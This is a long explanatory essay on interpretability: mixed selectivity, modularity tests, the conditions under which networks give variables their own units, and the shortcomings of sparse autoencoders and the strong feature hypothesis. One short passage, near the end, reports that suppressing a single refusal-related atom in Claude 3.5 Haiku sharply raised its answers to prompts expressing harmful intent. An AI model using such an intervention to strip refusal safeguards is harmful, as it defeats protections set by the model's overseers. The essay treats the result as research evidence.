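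The published proof of that extension was wrong, and a corrected version adds the assumption that each unit's activity is a linear function of the variables. Without this assumption, mixed units can use less energy than unmixed ones. The counterexample has four units and two variables spread evenly between −1 and 1. Two units carry the positive and negative parts of the variables' scaled sum, and the other two carry those of their scaled difference. Every unit is mixed, and the code's energy is 2/3, compared with 4/3 for the best linear code with equally large readout weights.

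Four unmixed units that carry the positive and negative parts of each variable also use an energy of 2/3, with the same readout weights. So when units can switch off for half of their range, as rectified units can, the energy in this example no longer favours one set of axes over another. The theorems therefore do not explain why nonlinear networks separate variables. The evidence that these networks do so comes from simulations.

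In those simulations, shallow linear networks with six independent variables developed a separate set of units for each variable only with nonnegativity and penalties on both activity and weights. Penalties that encourage sparse activity did not separate the variables. Deep networks with rectifiers also separated the variables, but only in their later layers when the input was a nonlinear distortion of the variables. This would be expected if separation begins where the activity becomes a linear function of the variables.

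### Which combinations of values occur

Independence is a strong assumption, since most variables in the world are related. In *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024) replaced it with a condition on which combinations of values occur.

The condition follows from comparing one mixed unit with a set of pure units that have the same weights. A unit's energy is its variance plus the square of its average, and its average must be just high enough to keep its lowest activity at zero. Subtract from each variable its mean, and choose its sign so that its lowest value is no further from the mean than its highest. Each variable then gets its own units in the cheapest linear code if, for every set of weights w that involves at least two variables,

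(minᵢ Σⱼ wⱼsⱼᵢ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ · minᵢ sⱼᵢ)²

where sⱼᵢ is the value of variable j in sample i and ⟨ ⟩ is an average over samples. The first term on the left is the cost of the mixed unit's baseline, the second accounts for correlations, and the right side is the cost of the pure units' baselines. If a single choice of w breaks the inequality, at least some units in the cheapest code are mixed. The theorem requires more units than variables.

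Tone and rule satisfy this condition. They are uncorrelated, and the lowest value of pa + qb is −(|p| + |q|), so the condition is (|p| + |q|)² > p² + q², which is true whenever both weights are nonzero. The condition still holds if the two variables are strongly related. Suppose the high tone comes with rule 1, and the low tone with rule 2, in 90% of trials. The correlation is then 0.8, but all four combinations still occur, and separate units are still more efficient.

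Suppose the network must also represent the correct action, ab, as a third variable. Each pair of variables still occurs in all four combinations, and all the correlations are zero, but only four of the eight triples can occur. With all three weights equal to 1, the sum a + b + ab is 3 in one condition and −1 in the other three. The left side is then 1 and the right side 3, so the requirement is not met. Each row of the table compares the energy of codes that place the conditions at equal distances from one another.

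| Variables to represent | One variable per unit | Alternative code |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and rule, independent | 100 | 150 (rotated by 45 degrees) |
| Tone and rule, correlation 0.8 | 100 | 150 (rotated by 45 degrees) |
| Tone, rule and correct action | 150 | 100 (one unit per condition) |

In the last row, each unit of the lower-energy code is at 10 in one condition and at zero in the other three. These units are nonlinearly mixed for tone and rule, and they arise purely from saving energy. Dorrell and colleagues also state a shorter test that checks the variables two at a time. That test is not sufficient as written, because in the third row every pair passes but the variables still mix. Their verbal description, that all the extreme corners of the joint distribution must occur, gives the right answer.

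Dorrell and colleagues prove that a linear recurrent network that must produce two oscillations mixes them in the same units if one frequency is a whole multiple of the other. For example, cos 2t is 1 whenever cos t is 1 or −1, so the two are never at their lowest values together. If the ratio of the frequencies is irrational, every combination of values eventually comes close to occurring, and the network represents the oscillations in separate units.

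Nonlinear networks followed the same trends. In one experiment, a network saw an image with a single lit pixel and reported which of nine regions it was in and where it was within the region. Separate hidden units encoded the two answers when the answers were independent and the network had the biological constraints. Removing extreme combinations of the answers from the training data led individual units to encode both, but removing combinations along the diagonal did not. In related experiments, correlating the answers while keeping the extreme combinations disrupted the separation much less than removing those combinations.

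The condition may also explain two conflicting recordings from the rat entorhinal cortex, whose grid cells fire at regularly spaced positions. In one study, rewards could appear anywhere in some sessions, and the grid cells coded only for space. In the other, rewards stayed in fixed positions all day, and the cells became mixed. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks to report their position and their distance from a reward, and varied the proportion of rooms with fixed rewards. Separate units coded for position and distance until all the rooms had fixed rewards.

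The theory assumes perfect reconstruction, so even a very rare combination of variables counts fully. When Dorrell and colleagues allowed some error, the network ignored very improbable combinations. The theory also leaves out noise and any requirement to compute something new from the variables. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) extends the condition to variables that are already linearly mixed when they reach the network, and includes the earlier result as a special case.

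### Looking for modules off the neurons' axes

A network's tasks may rely on separate parts of its activity even if its units are mixed. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) tested this by deletion. They used the standard from neuropsychology, a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs one ability but spares another, and a second injury does the reverse.

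They trained recurrent networks of 256 units on 11 of the tasks from Yang and colleagues, with either softplus or tanh units. All the networks exceeded 95% accuracy on every task. For a pair of tasks, they then looked for a transformation that divides the activity into three blocks of coordinates, one for each task and one for the remainder. The transformation could take three forms:

- a permutation, which only sorts the units into groups
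- a rotation, which allows any set of perpendicular axes
- an invertible linear map, which also allows axes that are not perpendicular, with a limit on how much it can stretch the space

They trained the transformation so that a linear readout of each block could perform that block's task. Then they ran the network on new trials, set one block to zero at every time step, transformed the activity back, and let the network continue. Their double dissociation index is

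index = smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy − larger of the two unintended drops

with negative values counted as zero. If deleting the first block lowers accuracy on the first task by 0.6 and on the second by 0.1, and deleting the second block lowers the second by 0.5 and the first by 0.05, the index is 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4.

The main comparison used two unrelated tasks. In one, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. Saha and colleagues first measured each unit's preference by dividing the difference between its variances in the two tasks by their sum. The absolute value of this preference exceeded 0.5 for 74% of units in the softplus network and 30% in the tanh network.

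| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units ranked by their preference | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Learned invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, deleting the units that seemed most specialised for one task impaired a different task about as much. A learned search for better groups of units raised the index only to 0.08, while the rotation reached 0.37 with the same weights. The tasks were separable, but along directions to which nearly every unit contributed.

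The index for softplus networks is slightly lower for invertible maps than for rotations, even though every rotation is an invertible map. This means the search does not always find the best division, so low values are weaker evidence than high ones.

Tasks that share a computation did not separate. When one task was the same comparison with either a delay or a cue for which input to attend to, the best index over all settings was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. This is reassuring about the method, because a transformation flexible enough to separate any two tasks would have separated these too. The main result therefore depends heavily on which two tasks are chosen.

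Saha and colleagues also trained ten tanh networks on the motion-or-colour task of Mante and colleagues. The invertible map produced a dissociation, with an index of about 0.28 when each block had 15 dimensions, but neither sorting the units nor rotating the axes did. Deleting the motion block reduced accuracy on motion to about chance and accuracy on colour by less than 4%. A random map that stretched the space by the same amounts gave an index of 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers gave 0.01.

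For comparison, the researchers found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion signal, and the same for colour. Both directions explained about three quarters of the variance, and they were nearly perpendicular. Deleting either one changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. The signal may be spread over several directions, or the recurrent connections may restore what the deletion removes. A direction can therefore predict a variable well even when the network barely depends on that direction, so a successful linear probe does not show that the direction is a functional component of the network.

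The paper makes a similar case for pretrained image networks, where it separates the content of a picture from its artistic style (and, in language models, syntax from meaning). The researchers looked up each picture's nearest neighbours within each block and measured how much more often the intended block found pictures that matched. In one such network, Swin-Base, the ratios were:

| Transformation | Style | Content |
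|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 |
| Invertible map | 16.1 | 5.3 |

This test measures what each block encodes. It does not involve deleting anything, so it cannot show that the network uses the division.

These blocks are not individual features, which Saha and colleagues say they are not trying to recover. A 15-dimensional block for motion could contain several interpretable directions, a set of unnamed interactions, or both. The search also requires specifying in advance which two functions to look for. The result means that mixed units are no longer an argument against separable computation, but it doesn't establish whether each part breaks down further into directions with one meaning each, as the strong feature hypothesis requires.

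### What favours factoring and what favours mixing

A network tends to give a variable its own direction when many outputs depend on that variable through simple sums. A network with a single output can discard everything that output doesn't need, as the monkeys' neurons began to do when only one combination predicted the reward. An output that depends on the exclusive-or of two variables forces the network to represent their interaction, though the interaction may itself become a useful variable.

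The conditions are stricter for the variable to also have its own units. Nonnegative activity, a penalty on activity and weights, more units than variables, and training data that include the extreme combinations all help. The difference between softplus and tanh networks is consistent with this, since only softplus keeps activity positive. But the theory does not fully cover this difference, because these networks are nonlinear and the training that Saha and colleagues describe includes no explicit penalty on activity.

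Units are expected to mix variables when extreme combinations of the variables' values are missing from the training data, when the network needs interactions between variables, or when units can be positive and negative and no axis is penalized less than another. Mixing can also remain from initialization, since a randomly wired layer is mixed before training, although random wiring alone produced less mixing than the prefrontal recordings showed.

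### From a few task variables to models trained on text

The networks in these studies have many more units than variables. Johnston and Fusi used five variables, and the recurrent networks had 256 units for 11 tasks. If large language models represent far more features than they have dimensions, they cannot have a separate unit for each feature, regardless of energy use.

In superposition, units typically respond to several features without combining them nonlinearly, and the features can still be recovered if few are active at once. According to Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, the number of dimensions needed grows as k·ln(n/k), for n features of which k are active. With 100,000 features and 50 active, that is about 380, multiplied by a constant. A small network with spare units could therefore keep variables in separate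 units while a large one mixes them, even if both represent every variable along a fixed direction.

The theory of missing combinations suggests why the two cases are connected. Two rare, independent features are almost never active together, so a network that tolerates some error can ignore that combination. Dorrell and colleagues found that their networks did ignore very improbable combinations. The toy models of superposition use the same fact when they store two rare features on one axis.

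Compression also makes networks hard to compare. Liu and colleagues show that if two networks represent the same n features in m dimensions through unrelated random projections, their score on standard similarity measures is roughly m/n when m is much smaller than n. For 100,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the score is about 0.01, although the features are identical. Low similarity between a small task network, a brain area and a language model is therefore weak evidence that they represent different things.

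Two more differences limit the comparison. In the layers where language models pass information along, individual units have no special role, so an argument about the resources each unit uses hardly applies. Also, an experimenter who trains a network on five variables knows what the variables are, which combinations occur and what the outputs require. No such list exists for text, so nobody can check whether the conditions for factoring hold. The result about directions carries over best. Predicting the next word amounts to many classifications at once, read linearly from the last layer, so variables with additive effects on the log-odds of many words should get their own directions. Where the meaning of a combination differs from the sum of its parts, as in an idiom or a negated phrase, the same training favors keeping an interaction between the parts.

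## Sparse dictionaries and combined features in language models

A sparse dictionary fitted to a language model can contain atoms that stand for combinations of features even if the network only adds those features, so finding such atoms doesn't show that the features interact. Smith's post on the strong feature hypothesis illustrates this with a model that represents coloured shapes through a colour feature (red, blue or green) and a shape feature (circle, triangle or square). The model uses six directions, but a large enough autoencoder may learn nine atoms, one for each coloured shape.

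### Six atoms or nine

Suppose each colour and each shape has its own direction of length 1, with all six at right angles to each other. The activity for a red triangle is the sum of the red and triangle directions, and this sum has a squared length of 2.

A dictionary of the six separate atoms rebuilds this activity exactly with two coefficients of 1, for a total of 2. A dictionary with one atom of length 1 for each of the nine coloured shapes also rebuilds it exactly, using only the "red triangle" atom with a coefficient of √2, or about 1.41. Training a sparse autoencoder penalises either the sum of the coefficients or the number of active atoms, and both are lower with the nine-atom dictionary. The penalty therefore favours the combinations even though the code is purely additive.

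The advantage grows with the number of variables. For six variables with three values each, all additive and all at right angles, the options include:

| Each atom stands for a value of | Atoms in the dictionary | Active at once | Sum of coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| one variable | 18 | 6 | 6 |
| a pair of variables | 27 | 3 | 4.24 |
| a triple of variables | 54 | 2 | 3.46 |
| all six variables | 729 | 1 | 2.45 |

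Every row reconstructs the activity exactly. Widening the dictionary to find missing features therefore also allows atoms that are further from the variables the network adds.

Now suppose each coloured shape also has a vector of length 1, at right angles to all six directions. These added vectors sum to zero over the three shapes of each colour and over the three colours of each shape. They are a true interaction, because they cancel out when averaged over all red things or all triangles, so no colour atom or shape atom can absorb part of them. The activity for each coloured shape then has a squared length of 3.

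| Network's code | Dictionary | Sum of coefficients | Squared length left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 6 separate atoms | 2 | none |
| Additive | 9 combinations | 1.41 | none |
| With interaction | 6 separate atoms | 2 | one third |
| With interaction | 9 combinations | 1.73 | none |
| With interaction | 6 separate atoms and 9 interactions | 3 | none |

The nine combinations have the lowest penalty in both cases, so finding a "red triangle" atom in a trained dictionary is no evidence that the network treats red triangles as anything more than red and triangular.

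Comparing the activity patterns directly is better. If the code is additive, the pattern for a blue circle plus that for a red triangle minus that for a red circle equals the pattern for a blue triangle. Klindt and colleagues give a similar example from an image network, where the activity for a pink ball minus that for a ball plus that for an elephant comes close to the activity for a pink elephant. They present it as a local example and do not claim that all concepts combine this way.

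The comparison is quite sensitive to interactions. If the interaction vectors in the coloured-shape example are spread symmetrically, the cosine between the predicted and actual blue-triangle patterns falls from 1 to 0.16. It still falls to 0.83 if the interaction vectors have length 0.3 and make up only about 4% of the squared length. An interaction that small would hardly affect the reconstruction error of a dictionary with six separate atoms.

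### A feature for every combination

The prefrontal recordings suggest an argument against the strong feature hypothesis. A dictionary of separate task variables cannot reconstruct nonlinearly mixed activity, just as the six atoms could not reconstruct the patterns with an interaction. Smith does not make this argument, but he appeals to biology more generally. He asks whether anyone would expect every feature in a human mind, or even an insect's, to match a simple concept and, if not, why AI models should be different.

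A defender can answer by adding an atom for every combination. With 20 two-valued variables, that takes more than a million atoms, or about 3.5 billion if combinations can leave some variables open, such as "red and large, whatever the shape". If any yes-or-no division of the combinations can count as a feature, even five variables allow about 4.3 billion features. A hypothesis that accepts all of these as possible features can fit any set of average responses, so it predicts very little about what a recording will show.

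Smith makes a similar point about dictionaries, citing Leo Gao's observation that an autoencoder of unlimited width is uninteresting because it could learn one atom for every data point. He compares such a dictionary to the memory of Funes, a Jorge Luis Borges character who invents a separate name for each number and cannot see why this is the opposite of a number system.

The hypothesis has content only if its defender says which features exist before seeing the cases they are meant to explain. Suppose a researcher fits dictionaries to eight of the nine coloured shapes in the additive code, leaving out the blue triangle. The dictionary with six separate atoms for colours and shapes reconstructs the missing pattern exactly, because it already has atoms for blue and for triangle. The dictionary of combinations has only eight atoms, one for each coloured shape it was fitted to. If coefficients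 must be positive, as in most sparse autoencoders, its best single atom recovers a quarter of the squared length of the blue-triangle pattern, and its best mixture, which uses four atoms, recovers two thirds.

Smith named another prediction in the discussion under his post. If a network has a true set of features, a wide enough, well-tuned autoencoder should converge on it, perhaps with a visible change in the scaling curves when it does. As far as he knew, nobody had found evidence of this, even in toy models. He added that defenders can always rescue the hypothesis by defining "feature" more vaguely, and that they often do.

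A third prediction is that the network uses the atoms, so changing one should change the network's behaviour in the way its description implies, wherever the atom is active. The September 2026 survey by Shi and colleagues reviews evidence on all of these points. It distinguishes claims that are easily confused, such as that activity contains information about a feature, that a method has found the right direction for it, and that the network depends on it.

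### Whether the atoms converge

Wider dictionaries often replace one atom with several narrower ones, which interpretability researchers call feature splitting. The wider dictionary may have found real distinctions, but Makelov and colleagues (2025) tested whether splitting could also happen without any. Their data had only two true features, each a round cloud of points in a 100-dimensional space. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed atoms had a lower combined reconstruction error and sparsity penalty than the best two-atom dictionary across a wide range of penalty weights.

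Something similar appeared in GPT-2 small, an OpenAI language model. In sentences where the model has to predict who receives something, the position of the names is a yes-or-no property, but it was split across at least ten dictionary atoms, each active on a small set of prompts with no obvious theme.

A related failure is *absorption*, in which an atom for a general feature stays inactive in cases that a more specific atom covers. Suppose 10% of words begin with S and 1% are the word "short". If one atom represents "begins with S", another represents "short", and both are active on "short", the average sum of coefficients is 0.09 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.11. If the "short" atom also includes the S direction, the S atom can stay inactive on that word. The sum of coefficients on "short" then falls from 2 to about 1.41, and the average falls to about 0.104, with no change in the reconstruction. This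 is the same calculation as in the coloured-shape example.

Chanin and colleagues (2025) derived this effect and found an instance in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. One atom detects words beginning with S fairly well but is inactive on "short". On that word, removing the atom for "short" lowered the model's preference for the correct first letter by more than 6 units on a log-odds scale, while removing any other single atom changed it by less than 0.5. Someone who read the S atom's description would reasonably but wrongly expect it to be active on all S words.

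Shi and colleagues describe a partial remedy, the *Matryoshka* autoencoder. Its first few atoms must reconstruct the activity reasonably well alone, as must the first few hundred, and so on, which stops specific atoms from replacing general ones. In one comparison, the rate of first-letter absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05, while explained variance fell by two percentage points. But the method imposes a hierarchy on the dictionary, so finding one there does not show that the network itself is hierarchical.

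Dictionaries from independent training runs also agree only in part. Leask and colleagues (2025) fitted two dictionaries of 3,072 atoms to the same activity from different random starts, and 94% of the atoms in one had a close counterpart in the other. They then applied the method to atoms, fitting 2,304 "meta-atoms" to the 49,152 atoms of a larger dictionary for GPT-2. Using about four meta-atoms per atom, they explained 55% of the variance among the atoms. They interpret many atoms as combinations of simpler concepts, as expected from the coloured-shape calculation, but they did not test whether the network uses the atoms or the meta-atoms.

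The disagreement between runs may matter less than it seems. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that the atoms that reappear across runs carry most of the information that matters for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable atoms mostly respond to rare details of wording, but they lie in small subspaces that do reappear. Runs that agree on a subspace but not on its axes support a weaker claim than the strong feature hypothesis, which requires consistent axes.

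Nobody knows the true features of a trained language model, so a fair test of convergence requires artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, generated activity as sparse sums of them, and fitted dictionaries with 3,200 atoms. According to Shi and colleagues, two common kinds of autoencoder explained about two thirds of the variance, but only three of the true directions had an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. When some features were much more frequent than others, 7% to 9% of the directions were matched, and almost all of these were frequent features. Another kind of autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of atoms active on each input, recovered 99.9% of the directions when all features were equally frequent. Autoencoders can therefore recover known features, but good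 reconstruction does not show whether they have.

### Near-random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues ran a second check on real language models. They froze either the atoms or the part of the autoencoder that computes the coefficients at random starting values, or let the atoms move only slightly from where they began. They trained everything else as usual and compared the results with fully trained dictionaries.

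| Test | What it measures | Near-random | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | how well a verbal description predicts when an atom is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Sparse probing | how well the best single atom detects a named concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| RAVEL | whether an edit changes one attribute and spares the others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Dictionaries with atoms fixed at random directions scored between 0.57 and 0.62 on RAVEL, while those with slightly adjustable atoms scored as high as 0.78. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that success at editing cannot by itself distinguish learned features from a good spread of random directions.

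The controls are only partly random, since their thresholds and one half of the autoencoder are still trained on real activity. Trained dictionaries also have a clearer lead when a probe may use five atoms instead of one, by 3% to 8% of their score. In the name-tracking task, Makelov and colleagues found that frozen random atoms gave much worse control over the model's answers than learned atoms. The results from the controls mainly discredit particular scores, as Shi and colleagues point out, and a score that cannot detect learning is not evidence that there was nothing to learn.

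People can also find meanings in directions that have none. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) gave annotators the sentences that most strongly activated a direction in the language model BERT. The annotators saw a pattern in 80% of the sets for individual units and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of sets of randomly chosen sentences. If people can state a meaning for most random directions, the requirement that each atom have an understandable meaning is easy to satisfy, and the monosemanticity assumption needs a stricter test than an annotator's description.

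Games can be used to test sparse dictionaries because the state of the board is known. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) fitted dictionaries to models that had learned chess from transcripts of moves. The best dictionaries scored 0.85 at reconstructing the board from their atoms, against 0.01 for dictionaries fitted to an untrained model of the same design. The best dictionaries therefore captured something the models had learned in training. Linear probes scored 0.98, however, so the dictionaries missed part of what the models represented linearly.

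### Readable but not used

A linear probe can also find combinations of features that a network never learned to compute. Hänni and colleagues (2024) proved that a single layer of suitable random neurons makes every pairwise "and" of its input features linearly readable, provided that few features are active at once. Some neurons happen to receive both feature 1 and feature 2 and respond more strongly when both are present. A readout that averages over these neurons recovers "1 and 2" with an error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of neurons in the layer, up to logarithmic factors.

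A layer with 1,000 input features has 499,500 such pairs, all linearly readable before any training. If linear readability were enough to make something a feature, a random layer would have about half a million features for combinations it was never trained to compute. Random wiring in the prefrontal cortex raises the same difficulty, but researchers can intervene on an artificial network to see what it depends on.

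Interventions show that a direction's share of the activity does not reliably indicate its importance. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) derived directions from how sensitive a model's output is to its internal activity, then split a concept's activity pattern into the part along a few of these directions and the rest. The first part held only 6% to 7% of the pattern's variance. Swapping it for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, while swapping the rest did so in 5%. Their report covers an Anthropic model that outsiders cannot examine, and Shi and colleagues found no replication.

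Braun and colleagues (2024) found that one dictionary used 593 atoms for a single high-variance direction, although disturbing that direction after the first word of the text barely changed the model's output. A dictionary trained to preserve the model's output and later activity used two atoms for the same direction. An autoencoder judged by reconstruction alone can therefore devote hundreds of atoms to something the network hardly uses while failing to represent a small interaction that the network relies on.

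Under the strong hypothesis, atoms also account for all or nearly all of the computation, but every dictionary so far has left some of it unexplained. Engels and colleagues (2025) fitted the unexplained share of variance in one layer of Gemma 2 9B as 0.186 + 2.708·d^(−0.317), where d is the number of atoms. By this formula, 16,000 atoms leave about 31% unexplained and a million leave 22%, and the share stays above 18.6% however many atoms are added. That floor is an extrapolation beyond the dictionary sizes they tested, and it might reflect the limits of the method rather than the network.

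Tracing computations from one layer to the next also leaves a remainder. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found that 39% of the weighted influence from a model's input to its output passed through error terms that no atom explained.

### Days on a circle

Some of the features that dictionaries miss may not be single directions. Engels and colleagues found that when GPT-2 small processes the days of the week, the activity patterns lie in calendar order around a circle in a plane. They found the same structure for months and years. If day k sits at the point (cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7), then two fixed directions describe all seven days exactly, which is consistent with the weak linear representation hypothesis. But the coefficient on either direction has no meaning by itself, and rotating the pair of axes gives an equally good description. A dictionary with positive coefficients can instead have one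 atom per day, each easy to name, but this list omits that Sunday is next to Monday.

Smith has cited the circles as evidence that not all features are one-dimensional. He expects that one could still fit them into the strong hypothesis by adding enough ad hoc assumptions.

Prieto and colleagues (2026) dispute whether the circle is the feature. They obtained a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into a small layer. On this account, a model may have a separate feature for each month, and superposition produces the circle because those features tend to occur together. Either arrangement can produce the same points, so the geometry of the average patterns cannot show which one the model has.

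Interventions give limited evidence that models use these circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, replacing only the activity in the circular plane with that from another prompt reproduced most of the effect of replacing the whole layer. Engels and colleagues take this to show that the plane is sufficient to carry the answer, but do not claim that the model calculates by moving around the circle. GPT-2 small, a smaller model, also has clean circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days and 10 of 144 about months correctly, so a model can evidently have this geometry without being able to do the task it seems suited to.

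Bhalla and colleagues (2026) studied how sparse dictionaries encode curved representations in Llama 3.1 8B. Each atom was active over part of the curve, much as a sensory neuron is tuned to part of a stimulus range, and the dictionaries needed far more atoms than the curve had dimensions. When the curve represented calendar years, most dictionaries learned some atoms for the final digit and others for the decade. Each atom has a plain meaning, but reading them one at a time would not reveal that they describe a single curve.

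### Always present or mostly absent

Like prefrontal neurons, neurons in language models respond to several things, so the neuroscience of mixed selectivity can seem like evidence about language models. Liu and colleagues write that superposition typically gives rise to mixed selectivity, meaning neurons that respond to multiple independent features. This mixing is mostly linear, so it doesn't require the features to interact.

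Shi and colleagues distinguish nonlinear mixed selectivity from superposition, with good reason. The claimed benefit of nonlinear mixed selectivity is that a linear readout can make more classifications, whereas the question about superposition is how well a decoder can recover more features than there are dimensions.

The statistics of the inputs differ as well. In a laboratory task, every variable has a value on every trial: there is always some tone and always some rule. In a language model, nearly all features are absent from any one input, since most sentences do not mention elephants or contain French. Superposition depends on this. When a rectifier recovers two on-off features from one shared axis, as in the toy models, and each is on independently with probability p, the explained share of each feature's variance is

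1 − p/(1 − p)

This is 0.99 if each feature is on in one input out of a hundred and 0.89 if each is on in one out of ten. It is zero, no better than always guessing the average, if each is on in half of the inputs, as in a balanced experiment with two on-off variables.

The methods of recovery also differ. Orhan and Ma's finding that mixing impairs the decoding of individual stimuli applies to unbiased or linear estimators. A rectifier with a negative bias, which ignores small signals, is neither unbiased nor linear, and it makes sparse features recoverable.

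Because interactions and superposition are distinct, each field can draw only limited conclusions from the other. A prefrontal population that reaches its maximum dimensionality on 24 balanced conditions is evidence of interactions, but not of superposition. A neuron in a language model that responds to several unrelated topics may reflect overlapping directions, chance in its starting weights or a rotation of the axes, none of which involves an interaction. Interactions and superposition can also occur together, for example when a layer holds thousands of sparse features in superposition and some of them are combinations, such as a negated adjective.

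### Where dictionaries have helped

Dictionaries have worked well, especially for finding particular features rather than listing all of them. Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to identify people's professions from the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model, using data in which gender perfectly predicted the answer. An annotator read descriptions of the 67 atoms that most influenced the classifier, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, and switched them off. On balanced test data, the lowest accuracy for any group rose from 24% to 76%. Switching off 55 random atoms left it at 24%.

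This is good evidence that the atoms separated gender from profession in a way a person could recognise and that the classifier depended on them. In Gemma-2-2B the gain was smaller, from 18% to 50%. A method that used 20 hand-picked keywords and no dictionary reached 68% on Pythia, which was worse than the dictionary edit, and 87% on Gemma, which was much better.

Changing a single atom can also have a large effect. According to a November 2025 update from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 two-choice questions correctly, but only 48% of them when the prompts also expressed a harmful intent. Suppressing one atom associated with refusal raised accuracy to 93%. The researchers did not report what else the intervention changed.

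Dictionary atoms do less well against other methods when the target concept is known in advance. Wu and colleagues (2025) compared ways of steering a model towards each of 500 concepts, scoring the output from 0 to 2 for fluency, instruction-following and presence of the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored 0.89, and dictionary atoms scored 0.17. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) showed that much of this gap came from choosing the wrong atoms. With better selection, atoms steered nearly as well as a fine-tuned version of the model, but still less well than prompting. Ordinary supervised classifiers have also generally matched or beaten dictionaries at detecting known concepts.

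The advantage of a dictionary is that nobody has to name a concept before looking for it. In one of the earlier successes that Klindt and colleagues review, people picked the odd word out of a group correctly 57% of the time when the groups came from ordinary word vectors and 71% when they came from sparse ones. They also agreed with one another more often on the sparse groups. Liu and colleagues found that pretrained vision and language models are more similar when compared through their dictionary atoms than through their raw activity, as one would expect if the models share features but combine them differently.

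None of these uses needs the strong feature hypothesis. They need only the weak hypothesis, that many atoms track something real, and a check of the chosen atom's effect. Inspecting every feature to certify that a network is safe is different, because it would fail if a feature were absorbed, the remainder were large, or a dangerous combination had no atom of its own.

### Smith's second look

Smith also argued in his original post that a network could know something without having any atom for it. He borrows the distinction between explicit and tacit representation from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A cell in a spreadsheet represents a number explicitly. A chess program may rank one move above another because a search through positions 200 moves deep favoured it, and then only the system as a whole represents the reason. Explicit representations also cannot explain behaviour on their own.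 A player with an internal picture of the chessboard still has to choose a move on it, so the picture does not explain the choice.

In a later review of the post, Smith says that its argument was correct and that it anticipated a shift among researchers away from the strong hypothesis. He now thinks any version that includes monosemanticity probably always faced a fatal regress, because if a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, something must still explain how the feature understands the concept. He finds it more defensible to claim only that atoms are the network's main internal format, whether or not people can interpret them, though he is sceptical of that too. He thinks sparse autoencoders are more useful as approximate tools for exploring and debugging a model than as a way to find its true variables. Smith also writes that he should have been a bit more confident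 in the post's title and said that the hypothesis is wrong, not just that it could be.
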